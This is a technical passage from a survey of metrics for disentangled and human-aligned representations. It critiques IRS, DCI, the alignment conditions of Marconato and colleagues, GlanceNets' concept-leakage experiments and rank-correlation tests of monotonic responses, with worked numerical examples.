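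The paper compares IRS with DCI disentanglement, computed with random forests, and Modularity. It also reports informativeness, which is how accurately the forests predict the factors from all the units together. Higher is better in every column, and the models are listed in order of IRS.

| Model | IRS | Informativeness | DCI disentanglement | Modularity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β-TCVAE | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.16 | 0.92 |
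| Annealed β-VAE | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.35 | 0.86 |
| FactorVAE | 0.51 | 0.79 | 0.31 | 0.92 |
| DIP-VAE | 0.43 | 0.82 | 0.39 | 0.89 |
| VAE | 0.33 | 0.82 | 0.23 | 0.90 |

β-TCVAE comes first on IRS and last on DCI. Suter and colleagues give two reasons for its low DCI score: its designers did not count shape as a factor when they tuned it, and only a few of its ten units are active. With so many inactive units, the method of averaging matters. For the IRS column, each unit's weight is its largest deviation from its mean, so inactive units hardly count. The paper's main text and appendix contradict each other about which of the other two metrics weights its units, so some of the disagreement in the table may come from the averaging alone.

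Apart from ties, ranking the models by IRS gives the exact reverse of ranking them by informativeness. Five models are too few to establish a trend, but the pattern fits the definition of IRS, which measures how steadily each unit follows its own factor and does not penalize a model for leaving a factor out.

Averages over a whole model can hide differences between its units, so Suter and colleagues also compared the metrics on the 50 individual units. Units with high Modularity scores tended to have high IRS too, but some had a low IRS. For example, unit M_6 of the DIP-VAE model ranked in the top 18% on DCI and the top 33% on Modularity, but in the bottom 4% on IRS.

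M_6 mostly follows scale, and its mean output is almost linear in scale. But changing the horizontal position, vertical position or orientation can also change its output a lot. Suter and colleagues give two reasons why the other metrics missed this. M_6's relations with these three nuisance factors are noisy, and part of the effect appears only when several factors change together, whereas the other metrics relate a unit to one factor at a time.

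Small influences on a unit can add up. For example, let M = G_1 + ¼(G_2 + G_3 + G_4 + G_5), where the factors are independent and share the same evenly spaced values. G_1 accounts for 80% of the variance in M and each of the others for only 5%, so checking the factors one by one makes the unit look fairly clean. But the other four factors together can move M as far as G_1 can, and its IRS is 0.5.

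### Reading the response plots

Suter and colleagues illustrate the problem with the response plots described earlier, using a row of five for each unit. One plot shows the unit's main factor, which is the factor with the highest IRS, and includes a confidence band. Each of the other four shows sweeps of one nuisance factor, with a line for every value of the main factor.

The example of a good unit is M_3 from the same DIP-VAE model. Its main factor is vertical position, and it scores high on all three metrics. In the plots for shape, scale, orientation and horizontal position, a robust unit should give separate, level lines. The main factor for M_6 is scale, and its lines in the plots for the two positions and orientation are far from level. Reading a shape's scale from M_6 would therefore give different answers for the same shape in different places.

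These plots are more useful than a single number for finding which factor lowers the score. Level lines are necessary for a perfect score but not sufficient, because each plot changes one nuisance factor and averages over the rest. For the unit G_1 + (x − ½)(y − ½), the effect of x cancels out over the values of y, so every line is level. Its IRS for G_1 is only 0.67, however, because the score also covers joint changes of x and y.

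A perfect score does not determine the shape of the response to the main factor, since x³ and (x − ½)² both score 1 for x.

### One image can decide the score

Because IRS depends on a maximum, a very small part of the data can determine it. Suppose a unit copies scale on dSprites, outputting 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1 for the six levels, so its IRS is 1. If it outputs 1 instead of 0 for a single image of the smallest scale, the largest disagreement becomes about 1 for that scale and stays at 0 for the other five, so EMPIDA is 1/6. The furthest distance from the overall mean is 0.5, and the score drops to 1 − 0.167/0.5 = 0.67. This one error among 737,280 images lowers the score as much as mixing colour into size did in the worked example.

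If the unit made one such error at each of the six scales, each as large as the range from 0 to 1 allows, EMPIDA would be 0.8 and the IRS for scale would be −0.6. The score can therefore fall below 0, although its designers describe 0 as no robustness. The unit's IRS for each of the other factors would be about 0. Since a unit's overall score is its highest IRS across the factors, the procedure would no longer assign this unit to scale, even though it gives the right output for all but six images.

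Suter and colleagues argue that taking a maximum does not generally make the score vulnerable to outliers, because it compares mean outputs rather than outputs for single images. They add that a more robust estimate can replace the mean if outliers are likely. This defence works when there are many images for each combination of factor values. A complete grid such as dSprites has only one image per combination, so each "mean" is just the output for that image.

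Whether this sensitivity is a fault depends on the purpose. Suter and colleagues want a test that finds rare events with a large effect, and in a critical application a rare failure can matter more than the average case. For someone who only wants to know whether a unit broadly tracks scale, the score is far too strict. Looking at the image that produces the maximum would help, as would repeating the calculation with a high percentile instead of the maximum.

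### Continuous factors and sparse data

Scoring a continuous factor requires sorting its values into bins, which lowers the score of even a perfect unit. Suppose a unit copies a factor that is uniform between 0 and 1, and the factor's range is divided into B equal bins. Within a bin, the unit's output can differ from the bin's mean by up to 1/(2B), while its greatest distance from the overall mean is ½. The highest score one can expect is therefore about 1 − 1/B, or 0.9 for ten bins.

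Carbonneau and colleagues found this effect in their artificial representations, using ten bins. IRS stayed below 1 for a perfect representation. It was 0.9 when two or four units each copied the same factor exactly, and 0.8 when two units held the cosine and sine of an angle. The bins alone account for the lower value, because the cosine and sine each change by up to about 0.6 within a bin, so it does not mean that these units respond to other factors.

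Finer bins raise this ceiling but leave fewer images in each. Suter and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between bias and variance. They advise larger groups when the images are noisy but warn that wide bins make the score less sensitive. Carbonneau and colleagues knew of no procedure for finding the right balance.

The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of factors. Suter and colleagues report that the estimate usually works well for sets of one, two or three factors. But a unit's own score requires every combination of all the factors. Eight factors with ten bins each give 100 million combinations, so a fast algorithm is of limited help if most of them never occur in the data.

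Sparse data also alter what the score measures. Carbonneau and colleagues mixed increasing amounts of noise into a perfect representation and found that IRS fell linearly, which they consider ideal for a metric of how well the units preserve the factors. But IRS compares mean outputs, and independent noise averages out of a mean, so by definition the score should hardly have changed. It fell because, with 20,000 samples spread over 100 million combinations, almost every sample was the only one in its subgroup. With many samples for each combination, the same units would have scored much higher.

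Two later studies nevertheless describe IRS as needing little data. Carbonneau and colleagues found that 1,000 samples gave nearly the same score as 100,000. Locatello and colleagues computed each metric twice from only 100 examples and compared the two resulting rankings of their models. The rankings from IRS and the FactorVAE score were among the most stable. Both results show that the estimate is repeatable, but not that it is correct. Even 100,000 samples cover at most 0.1% of 100 million combinations, so both the small and the large sample may miss the worst case.

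Small samples also inflate the score more for factors with many levels. Among 100 images from dSprites, there are about 17 for each scale but only two or three for each orientation. The largest deviation within a group of two or three tends to be small, so a unit that outputs pure noise will score higher for orientation than for scale. Shuffling a unit's outputs across the images and recomputing its scores shows the size of this effect. Any score above 0 after shuffling is due to the sample size.

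### Inactive units and unmeasured factors

Some units of a trained VAE give nearly the same output for every image. If a unit's output never changes, EMPIDA and the distance it is divided by are both 0, so the score is undefined. If the output changes only slightly, the score is defined but can mislead, because it doesn't depend on the overall size of the changes. For example, a unit has a perfect IRS if its output rises from 0.5000 to 0.5001 as the object's scale increases and doesn't change with any other factor.

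Weighting each unit by its largest deviation keeps units whose outputs barely change from having much effect on a model's average score, but it also makes the average depend on the scale of the outputs. Multiplying one unit's outputs by ten leaves its score unchanged but gives it ten times the weight. Suter and colleagues consider the scores of individual units more informative than the average. The individual scores are also easier to interpret.

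A unit may also follow a factor that nobody has recorded. Carbonneau and colleagues took a perfect representation of eight factors and computed the metrics with labels for only some of them. The scores should have stayed the same because the representation had not changed, but the IRS changed. They explain that the method implicitly assumes a unit stops varying once all known factors are fixed, which is false for a unit that follows an unknown one. They advise against using metrics with this weakness outside controlled settings. Unrecorded factors can also undermine the correction for confounding, because one cannot hold a factor fixed without knowing its value.

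### Agreement with other metrics

Carbonneau and colleagues criticise intervention-based metrics in general for giving high scores to mixed units. This criticism applies less to IRS than to the BetaVAE and FactorVAE tests. Under its definition, an equal mixture of two factors scores about 0.5, whereas the BetaVAE test gave such mixtures a perfect score. In their own summary, Carbonneau and colleagues credit IRS with measuring whether each unit depends on one factor and how well the units preserve the factors, and they credit the other two tests with neither. They also rate IRS as poorly calibrated and unsuited to nonlinear relations, both because of the bins.

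In the wider comparison by Locatello and colleagues, IRS correlated only weakly with the other metrics, including the BetaVAE and FactorVAE scores. They note that the intervention-based tests should in theory be equivalent when the factors are independent and unconfounded, as they were in all eight datasets. They suspect that the difference comes from how IRS is computed, and its use of a maximum is an obvious candidate.

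IRS also depended unusually little on the random seed. Averaged across metrics, the choice of method and regularisation strength explained 59% of the variance in scores, and the seed accounted for the rest. For IRS, they explained between 82% and 97%, depending on the dataset. Disentanglement varied widely between seeds on the other metrics, so this consistency may not mean that IRS is reliable. IRS may partly reflect something that the training settings control directly.

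The number of active units is one possible explanation. Strong regularisation tends to switch units off, and a model with few active units has fewer left over to pick up mixtures of factors. Locatello and colleagues found that one version of DIP-VAE consistently scored lower on IRS than the other methods while doing about as well on the other metrics. This version pushes the variance of every unit towards 1, which keeps all ten units active even though dSprites has only five factors. Suter and colleagues' results also fit this explanation, since β-TCVAE had few active units and the highest IRS. One could test the explanation by comparing IRS among models with the same number of active units.

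Both later studies recommend DCI for general use, and Carbonneau and colleagues prefer the random-forest version, which ranked M_6 in the top 18%. DCI is better for finding which factor a unit mainly predicts, but it can miss a unit that several nuisance factors jointly move. Suter and colleagues themselves recommend using IRS alongside such metrics and choosing between them according to the application.

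## Alignment: one factor per unit and a monotonic response

IRS checks only that a unit depends on a single factor. Alignment also requires the unit to respond to that factor monotonically. *GlanceNets* (Marconato, Passerini and Teso, 2022) proposed a definition of alignment together with a new kind of image classifier, and Marconato and colleagues extended that definition in 2023.

### Naming a unit by turning a knob

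The definition starts from the person introduced earlier, who turns knobs and watches the units on a screen. Each knob sets one factor the person understands, and their task is to name the units. If they turn the size knob and only M_3 changes, they can call M_3 "size". Marconato and colleagues call this step name transfer. Researchers usually do this by encoding images with known factor values and looking for units that match.

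The name matters because people use it to interpret explanations. "The classifier chose this label because size was high" is informative only if M_3 represents what the person means by size.

The definition of alignment has one condition for each of the two ways name transfer can fail. Several factors may change the same unit, or one factor may change it in a way the person cannot follow.

### The two conditions

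Let I be the set of factors that the person understands and J the set of units that the person is meant to read. The representation is aligned if every unit in J has the form

M_j = μ_j(G_π(j), N_j)

Here π(j) is the factor assigned to unit j, μ_j is the unit's response to that factor, and N_j is independent noise. The assignment and the responses must satisfy two conditions.

**D1.** Every factor in I has at least one unit, and a unit ignores every factor but its own. If R stands for all the other factors, then for all values g and r

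p(M_j | do(G_π(j) = g, R = r)) = p(M_j | do(G_π(j) = g))

**D2.** The expected response is strictly monotonic, meaning that either E[μ_j(g′, N_j)] > E[μ_j(g, N_j)] whenever g′ > g, or E[μ_j(g′, N_j)] < E[μ_j(g, N_j)] whenever g′ > g.

The other factors in D1 include those the person does not understand, so a unit that mixes size with some obscure property of the image fails. Several units may follow the same factor, as when one gives a temperature in Celsius and another in Fahrenheit. Units outside J are unconstrained.

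The 2022 definition did not allow for noise. The 2023 version allows noise because training rarely produces an exact response, but D2 then restricts only the average response. Suppose a unit's mean output rises from 0 to 0.1 between the smallest and the largest scale, and its noise has a standard deviation of 1. The unit satisfies D2, yet a single output for the largest shape is higher than a single output for the smallest only about 53% of the time. The problem does not normally arise on dSprites, where each setting of the factors gives a single output.

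### Why D1 amounts to disentanglement

EMPIDA, the numerator of the IRS formula, is zero when changing the other factors does not move the unit while its own factor stays fixed. Marconato and colleagues prove that D1 holds exactly when every unit in J has an EMPIDA of zero for some factor in I.

If M_j depends only on its own factor and independent noise, then fixing that factor determines the distribution of M_j. Setting the other factors as well doesn't change that distribution, so every distance in EMPIDA is zero.

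For the other direction, suppose that EMPIDA is zero for the factor G_k but M_j also depends on a second factor. EMPIDA averages worst-case distances, which are never negative, so each of them must be zero. The distribution of M_j is then the same at every setting of the second factor, which contradicts the assumption.

The proof doesn't cover the requirement that every factor have a unit. If the person understands size and position, and both units in J copy size, EMPIDA is zero for both units even though neither represents position. An experimenter therefore needs to check separately that every factor has a unit.

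The proof also needs a broader EMPIDA than Suter and colleagues used. Theirs compares means, whereas Marconato and colleagues compare whole distributions. For example, let M = size + colour × noise, where the noise averages zero. Colour changes the spread of M but not its mean, so the original EMPIDA is zero and the unit gets a perfect IRS, even though it violates D1.

### Testing D2 on four units

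Marconato and colleagues point to two extreme responses that D1 allows, one that gives the same output for different factor values and one that shuffles the values arbitrarily. The table shows both on the six scales of dSprites, next to a curved response and one that levels off. None of the four units depends on any factor other than scale, so they all satisfy D1. Six levels form 15 pairs, and D2 requires the output to change in the same direction from the smaller scale to the larger in all 15.

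| Response | Outputs, smallest to largest scale | Rising pairs | Falling pairs | Ties | Meets D2? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curved | 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 | 15 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| Folded | 3, 2, 1, 1, 2, 3 | 6 | 6 | 3 | no |
| Shuffled | 4, 1, 6, 2, 5, 3 | 8 | 7 | 0 | no |
| Levelling off | 1, 2, 3, 4, 4, 4 | 12 | 0 | 3 | no |

The folded unit loses information, since an output of 2 could mean the second-smallest scale or the second-largest.

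The shuffled unit loses no information, since each output belongs to exactly one scale, and a program could decode it with a six-line table. For a continuous factor, however, no finite table would be enough. Even with six scales, a person adjusting the unit cannot predict what the next change will do.

A response is strictly monotonic if every step between neighbouring levels has the same sign, so scale can be checked with five comparisons instead of comparing every pair of levels.

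The condition is all-or-nothing, so outputs of 1, 2, 3, 5, 4 and 6 fail because of one small reversal, even though most people would still call the unit "scale". Marconato and colleagues accept that approximate alignment is usually enough and let the application determine how much deviation is acceptable. They also allow the test to cover only the values that matter. For example, a model that judges whether apples are ripe needs a unit that meets the condition for red, but it may not need the unit to do so for blue.

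### Why monotonic and not linear

A unit preserves its factor's meaning if it copies the factor exactly or rescales it, even if the units come in a different order from the factors. Requiring linearity would cover these cases, but Marconato and colleagues chose monotonicity because it also allows curved responses and, they argue, still guarantees that a person can transfer the factor's name to the unit. They add that an application can impose a stricter condition. Choosing monotonicity seems sensible, since people read curved scales such as decibels without trouble.

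They did not test the guarantee on people, and it looks too strong. The response x⁵⁰ is strictly monotonic between 0 and 1, but it rises only to about 0.005 as x goes from 0 to 0.9. Someone watching the screen would see almost no change for the first nine-tenths of the knob's turn and might conclude that it does not affect the unit.

D2 is easy to satisfy for a factor with only two levels, because any unit whose mean differs between "no glasses" and "glasses" has a monotonic response.

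Unordered categories such as shape cause the opposite problem, because g′ > g has no meaning for them. Many models represent these factors with one-hot coding, which uses one unit per category. The ellipse unit outputs 1 for ellipses and 0 for both other shapes, so it fails D2 however the shapes are ordered, even though a person can read it easily.

### Blocks of factors and blocks of units

Marconato and colleagues handle such cases with block-wise alignment. The experimenter sorts the factors and the units into non-overlapping blocks and requires each block of units to depend on only one block of factors:

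M_B = μ_B(G_Π(B), N_B)

B is a block of units and Π(B) is the block of factors assigned to it. Mixing within a block is allowed, so the three one-hot units can form one block assigned to shape. Two units that encode position in polar coordinates, as a distance and an angle, can form a block assigned to position X and position Y. Each of these two units depends on both X and Y, so it would fail the original D1.

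The new D2 replaces monotonicity with two requirements on the average response. It must be invertible, so that the units' mean outputs determine the factors, and simulatable, meaning that a person can work out the response in their head. For a single continuous factor, the paper also requires the response and its inverse to be smooth, which makes the response monotonic. For a single factor with discrete levels, the shuffled unit's response is invertible, so only simulatability excludes it.

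There is no formula for simulatability, but Marconato and colleagues suggest user studies. In their examples, rotating and shifting a coordinate system is easy to follow, whereas a conformal map, which preserves angles but can bend the whole picture, may be very hard to follow even though it is invertible. Factors in a block should also belong together in the person's mind, unlike nose shape and sky colour.

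The choice of blocks can decide the result. For example, the units size + colour and size − colour, a simple, invertible recoding of two factors, fail if size and colour have separate blocks but may pass if the two factors share one. An experimenter who chose the blocks after seeing the units could justify almost any mixture, so it is safer to fix the blocks in advance.

### Hot metal

Marconato and colleagues extend alignment to factors that cause each other, such as the temperature and colour of the heated metal described earlier. M_1 gives the temperature in Celsius, M_3 gives it in Fahrenheit, and M_2 gives the colour.

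| Intervention | M_1 and M_3 (temperature) | M_2 (colour) |
|---|---|---|
| Set the temperature | change | changes, because the metal changes colour |
| Set the colour | stay the same | changes |
| Set both | follow the chosen temperature | follows the chosen colour at any temperature |

All three units are aligned. When someone changes only the temperature, a good colour unit must change too, because a person who knows that heat changes the colour of metal would expect it to. The third row gives the proper test, in which the experimenter sets the colour and further changes of temperature must not change M_2. Marconato and colleagues prove that block-wise alignment guarantees this even when one block of factors affects another.

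The test requires the experimenter to set the colour independently of the temperature, for example by painting the metal. If that is impossible, the experimenter cannot distinguish a unit that responds only to colour from one that also responds to temperature.

Alignment also does not guarantee that a model treats temperature and colour as cause and effect. A model may have a faithful unit for each but no link between them. If a user changed the temperature unit by hand, the colour unit would not change, even though the user knows that heating metal can change its colour. Marconato and colleagues reserve a stronger term, aligned causal abstraction, for aligned models in which such changes also have the effects the user expects.

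### Linear DCI as a measure of alignment

In 2022, Marconato and colleagues measured alignment with the linear version of DCI. They rescale units and factors to lie between 0 and 1 and fit a linear regression that predicts each factor from all the units. Let b_ji be the absolute weight of unit M_j in the prediction of factor G_i. With n factors, the calculation is:

- b̄_ji = b_ji / Σ_l b_jl, the share of the unit's weight that goes to factor i
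- H_j = −Σ_i b̄_ji log_n b̄_ji, the entropy of these shares, which is 0 if the unit helps predict one factor and 1 if it helps predict all of them equally
- ρ_j = Σ_i b_ji / Σ_j,i b_ji, the unit's share of all the weights
- alignment = 1 − Σ_j ρ_j H_j

Suppose M_1 has weights of 0.9 for size and 0.1 for position, while M_2 has weights of 0 and 1. Their entropies are 0.47 and 0. Each unit has half the total weight, so the alignment is 1 − 0.5 × 0.47, or about 0.77.

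A second number, explicitness, measures how well the regression predicts the factors. It equals 1 − 6 × the mean squared error, because random guesses between 0 and 1 have an error of 1/6. Always guessing ½ halves that error for an evenly spread factor, so an explicitness of 0.5 can mean that the regression learned nothing.

If both numbers are 1 and there are as many units as factors, each factor is a linear function of one unit. Each unit is then a linear function of one factor, so it satisfies D1 and D2. Marconato and colleagues state this implication without restricting the number of units, but extra units can break it. Consider

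- M_1 = ½G_1 + ¼G_2
- M_2 = ½G_1 − ¼G_2
- M_3 = G_2

A regression can predict G_1 as M_1 + M_2 and G_2 as M_3. The penalty in their regression favours this solution because it has the smallest total weight. Both scores are essentially perfect, although M_1 and M_2 each mix two factors.

The entropies of individual units can also identify the wrong unit as mixed. If M_1 = G_1 and M_2 = (G_1 + G_2)/2, the regression recovers G_2 as 2M_2 − M_1. M_1 depends only on G_1 but helps predict both factors, so its entropy is 1. M_2 depends on both factors but is used only to predict G_2, so its entropy is 0. The total, 0.5, still correctly indicates a problem.

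The main drawback that Marconato and colleagues acknowledge is that linear DCI cannot account for curved responses that satisfy D2. With independent factors, this curvature lowers the explicitness score. A unit that copies a factor x, spread evenly between 0 and 1, has an explicitness of 1, but this falls to 0.92 for x³ and to 0.74 for x⁹, although all three units are perfectly aligned. The alignment number can stay at 1 even when a unit folds the factor, as (x − ½)² does, because that unit's weights are all zero and it drops out of the average. The alignment number should therefore be read together with the explicitness. For these reasons, the 2023 paper recommends measuring D1 and D2 separately, with IRS for D1 and a rank correlation for D2.

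### The GlanceNets experiments

A concept-based model is a classifier that first computes units for human concepts, then predicts a label from those units alone. The usual design, the concept bottleneck model, trains its units to match human annotations. GlanceNets, which Marconato and colleagues designed to improve alignment, add a VAE. Some units match annotated concepts and feed the classifier, and the model can use additional units to reconstruct the image.

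The experiments compared the two designs on dSprites, MPI3D (images of objects held by a robotic arm) and CelebA (photographs of celebrities with yes/no labels such as "smiling"). Both designs had the same encoder and number of units. Each dataset was tested with five different shares of the training images annotated, ranging from 1% to 100%, for a total of 15 comparisons.

GlanceNets had higher linear DCI in 13 of them and similar classification accuracy in 14. Their lead reached 15 percentage points on dSprites, was at least 8 on MPI3D, and was almost 8 on CelebA with full annotation. On CelebA with 10% of the images annotated, GlanceNets did slightly worse, and at 1% neither design worked well. The CelebA figures are averages over seven random seeds.

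On CelebA, the two designs predicted the annotated concepts almost equally well even where their alignment differed. Accuracy on the annotations is therefore a poor substitute for testing which other factors change the units' values.

These results are more informative about D1 than about D2. The CelebA factors all have two levels, so any response to them is monotonic. The 21 units for MPI3D match the total number of categories in its five categorical factors (6 + 6 + 2 + 3 + 4), which apparently leaves no units for the arm's two positions. Only dSprites has units for ordered factors with many levels, and one of those factors is an angle.

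### Concept leakage

Concept leakage occurs when a unit carries information about a factor it should ignore. Marconato and colleagues illustrate the harm with a "red" unit that also switches on for some blue objects. If the model then labels a blue object as positive, its explanation is that the object is red.

They measure leakage with a label Y that depends only on factors the units should ignore. The leakage Λ is the average log-likelihood of the best predictor of Y that sees the units, minus that of the best predictor that does not. It satisfies

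I(M_J; Y) ≤ Λ ≤ I(G_−I; Y)

where I(·;·) is mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another, and G_−I are the ignored factors. If Y is a balanced yes/no question about position, for example, leakage can be at most 1 bit. Aligned units have zero leakage, because by D1 they carry no information about the ignored factors.

Marconato and colleagues also infer the converse, that zero leakage means the units carry no such information. This step uses the data-processing inequality in the wrong direction. If a unit encodes horizontal position but the label depends only on vertical position, the leakage for that label is zero even though the unit encodes a factor it should ignore. A thorough test needs labels that cover every such factor.

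In the dSprites experiment, Marconato and colleagues trained models on shapes near the centre of the image. Five units learned shape, size and rotation from full annotations, and none was meant to encode position. They then froze the encoder, moved the shapes towards two opposite corners, and trained a simple classifier to predict from the five units which corner a shape had been moved towards. They report leakage as 2 × |accuracy − ½|, so 0% is chance and 100% is perfect prediction.

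A second experiment used handwritten digits. The models learned one unit for the digit 4 and one for the digit 5, and a classifier then used these two units to decide whether other digits were even or odd.

| Model | Leakage on dSprites | Leakage on digits |
|---|---|---|
| Concept bottleneck model | 80% | about 28% |
| GlanceNet without its input filter | 98% | about 30% |
| Full GlanceNet | negligible | about 2% |

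The filter in the full model rejects an image as unfamiliar if the model rebuilds it badly or if its unit values are far from those of every training class. Each threshold is set to keep 95% of the training images. For rejected images, Marconato and colleagues substituted a random label, which pushes the measured leakage towards zero. The filter rejected about 85% of the unfamiliar digits and almost all the displaced shapes.

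The low figures for the full model therefore show that the filter works. The units still leaked, and on dSprites a classifier could read position from them even more accurately than from the baseline's units. This is consistent with the theorem, because training never required them to be invariant to position. A unit can satisfy D1 over one range of factor values and violate it outside that range, so an experimenter should sweep the factors over all the values that will occur when the model is used.

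### Human concepts and the cost of annotation

Alignment is defined in terms of generative factors, but people do not always think in those terms. Marconato and colleagues give the example of a colour-blind observer, who cannot distinguish some wavelengths that affect the image. Similarly, most people do not understand the biological processes that ripen an apple and judge ripeness by redness, which does not cause the apple's appearance. The definition still works with a particular person's concepts in place of the factors. However, GlanceNets aim at the generative factors, which Marconato and colleagues list as one of the model's main weaknesses.

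Testing whether a representation matches a person's own concepts requires annotations from that person. Crowd workers cannot supply a doctor's concepts, and labels collected from online sources or language models may be incomplete or mix several meanings. Marconato and colleagues suggest training on generic labels first, then adjusting the model with a few labels from the person. They leave open how to estimate alignment without full annotations.

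Alignment itself would reduce the number of examples needed. With ten yes/no concepts, they estimate that matching an unaligned representation to the concepts could take up to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 examples. An aligned one needs about ten, because one intervention per concept reveals its unit. This reduction depends on knowing beforehand that the representation is aligned. *Sample-efficient Learning of Concepts with Theoretical Guarantees* (2025) assumes that each learned unit is already some transformation of a single factor, though the units may be in the wrong order, and learns the map from units to human concepts. Such a map can correct a curved response, so the units themselves need not satisfy D2.

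### Replies and extensions

Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, consider the 2023 framework too dependent on structural assumptions. Their alternative compares two ways of reaching an answer. The first is to run the model and translate its output into human terms. The second is to translate the model's inputs into human terms and let a person draw the conclusion. The model is interpretable to that person if both ways always give the same answer.

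An example from Barbiero and colleagues shows that this is not enough to fix the meaning of a unit. A model has units with the Latin names for "zero" and "one", but the "one" unit switches on for pictures of zeros. A translation that swaps the two names gives correct answers by both routes. They conclude that a separate alignment step must choose among the possible translations. Someone who could set the digit and observe the units would notice the swap immediately.

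Two papers from 2026 redefine alignment. *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* (2026) treats it as the problem of inferring a model's probable parameters given the true concepts. This definition describes how to obtain aligned units but gives no condition to check on a response curve.

In *The Standard Interpretable Model*, Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026) require that if a transformation of an object always raises a person's score for a concept, as enlarging an apple does for "size", it must also raise the model's score. The model's score can rise by any amount, because people's units of measurement are arbitrary. The condition uses the person's judgements directly, so it doesn't need the generative factors.

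Barbiero and colleagues' condition is stricter than D2 about direction. A unit whose output falls steadily as objects grow satisfies D2, but it doesn't count as "size" under their condition unless its sign is reversed. The condition also excludes many mixed units. Suppose a unit computes size + 0.5 × colour, and a transformation raises size by 0.1 and sets colour to 0. The person's score for size always goes up, but the unit's output drops by 0.4 for any object whose colour was 1.

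## Rank-correlation tests on interventional effects

IRS gives the same perfect score to x³ and (x − ½)², so testing D2, the requirement of a monotonic response, takes a second measurement that uses the order of the factor's levels. Marconato and colleagues describe one in a short passage, as one option among others:

1. Compute a score for D1, such as IRS, for every unit and factor, and match each unit with the factor it follows best. Two other scores they mention for this step are the mutual information gap and DCI-ES, an extension of DCI.
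2. Choose a factor G_i and hold all the others fixed.
3. Set G_i to a level g and then to another level g′, and record the mean outputs of the units at each.
4. Compute the squared distance between the two levels and the squared distance between the two sets of mean outputs.
5. Repeat for many pairs of levels, and compute Spearman's coefficient between the two kinds of distance.

Their equation 19 gives the two quantities to correlate:

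(g − g′)² and ‖E[M_J | do(G_i = g)] − E[M_J | do(G_i = g′)]‖²

J is the set of units that a person is meant to read, and the double bars stand for Euclidean length. The second quantity is the sum, over J, of the squared change in each unit's mean output. The coefficient is high if larger changes in the factor produce larger changes in the units' mean outputs. Squaring doesn't affect the coefficient because it preserves the order of the distances.

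### One distance for all the units

Equation 19 sums the changes of every interpretable unit, regardless of which factor each one follows, so it does not use the matching from step 1. If D1 holds exactly, this is harmless, because a sweep of scale changes only the units that follow scale and the rest contribute zero.

Real units satisfy D1 only approximately, so the sum can be misleading. Suppose M_1 outputs 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 at five levels of size. M_2 mainly follows position, with outputs in the hundreds, but size also affects it a little, adding 40, 10, 0, 10 and 40 at the five levels. M_1 alone would score 1.00, but the two units together score 0.13 because the side effect on M_2 is much larger than M_1's whole range. Rescaling the units first would reduce the problem, and computing the distance for one matched unit at a time would remove it.

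A joint distance can also fail to show that units mix factors. Let M_1 = x + y and M_2 = x − y, where x and y are the two positions. A change in either position moves both units by the same magnitude, so the joint distance is proportional to the size of the change. Both factors therefore score 1.00, even though each unit mixes them, so the equation cannot replace the test of D1.

A perfect joint score does not guarantee that each unit is monotonic. For example, suppose one unit outputs the cosine of an angle and another outputs its sine, and the angle is set to 0°, 45°, 90°, 135° and 180°. The outputs lie on a half circle, where a larger angle between two points always means a larger straight-line distance, so the score is 1.00. But the sine unit is not monotonic, because its output rises from 0 to 1 and then falls back to 0.

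### Correlating the level with one unit's response

D2 concerns the response of one unit to one factor, so a more direct test is to correlate the level itself with the unit's mean output:

ρ_ij = Spearman's coefficient between g and E[M_j | do(G_i = g)]

The response satisfies D2 on the tested levels exactly when the coefficient is 1 or −1, and the sign gives the direction.

*DiffAuction* (2026), a paper on generated advertising images, uses nearly the same check. For each scene and product combination, it correlates the target share of exposure with a measured outcome. It also computes the proportion of pairs of settings in which the higher target share had the higher outcome, counting ties as half.

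The difference between the direct test and the distance test is easiest to see with four units, each measured at five levels of a factor, numbered 0 to 4. In this example, the distance test uses one unit at a time.

| Response | Mean outputs at levels 0 to 4 | Distance test | Direct test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Steepening | 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Small reversal | 0, 1.0, 2.1, 3.6, 3.5 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
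| Folded | 4, 1, 0, 1, 4 | −0.05 | 0 |

The distance test puts the unit with a reversal above the steepening one, although only the steepening one satisfies D2. The ten pairs of levels for the steepening unit show why:

| Gap between levels | Rank of the gap | Distances between outputs | Ranks of those distances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 1, 3, 12, 48 | 1, 2, 4, 7 |
| 2 | 6 | 4, 15, 60 | 3, 5, 8 |
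| 3 | 8.5 | 16, 63 | 6, 9 |
| 4 | 10 | 64 | 10 |

The step from level 3 to level 4 moves the output by 48, three times as far as the three steps from level 0 to level 3 combined. The test counts this as a disagreement because a smaller change in the factor had a larger effect. A strongly curved response produces such disagreements even if it never reverses direction, so they are not evidence of a reversal. The small reversal lowers the rank correlation only slightly because the output stays close to a straight line.

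### A perfect distance score requires a straight line

When the levels are equally spaced, a single unit can score 1 on the distance test only if its response is linear. Suppose there are at least three levels, numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, and let m_k be the unit's mean output at level k.

A Spearman coefficient of 1 means that the two sets of distances have identical ranks, including ties. All neighbouring levels are the same distance apart, so all neighbouring outputs must also be separated by one common distance, c. This distance cannot be zero, because every output would then be the same and the coefficient would be undefined. Each step of the response is therefore either +c or −c.

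If two successive steps had opposite signs, m_k and m_{k+2} would be equal. But levels k and k+2 are further apart than neighbouring levels, so their outputs must differ by more than c. All the steps therefore have the same sign, and m_k = m_0 + ck or m_k = m_0 − ck. Conversely, a linear response scores 1.

Marconato and colleagues fault linear DCI because it cannot account for curved responses, but their proposed replacement also gives lower scores to units with curved responses. Using ranks removes the assumption that distances in the output are proportional to distances in the factor, but the response itself still has to be straight.

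The proof depends on exact ties, which noise or rounding error breaks. For a truly linear unit with no exact ties among its output distances, the highest possible score is 0.95 with five levels and 0.97 with six. A slightly curved response of 0, 1, 2.1, 3.3 and 4.6 also scores 0.95. In practice the distance test cannot distinguish these two units, so a score of 0.95 does not show that a unit is faulty.

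Unevenly spaced levels may produce no ties, and a mildly curved response can reach a distance score of 1. For example, the outputs 0, 1, 3.1 and 7.5 do so for the levels 0, 1, 3 and 7. The score therefore depends on the scale the experimenter uses to measure the factor. Re-expressing the steepening unit's factor so that its levels were 0, 1, 4, 16 and 64 would raise its score from 0.71 to 1.00 without changing the model. The direct test gives 1.00 on both scales.

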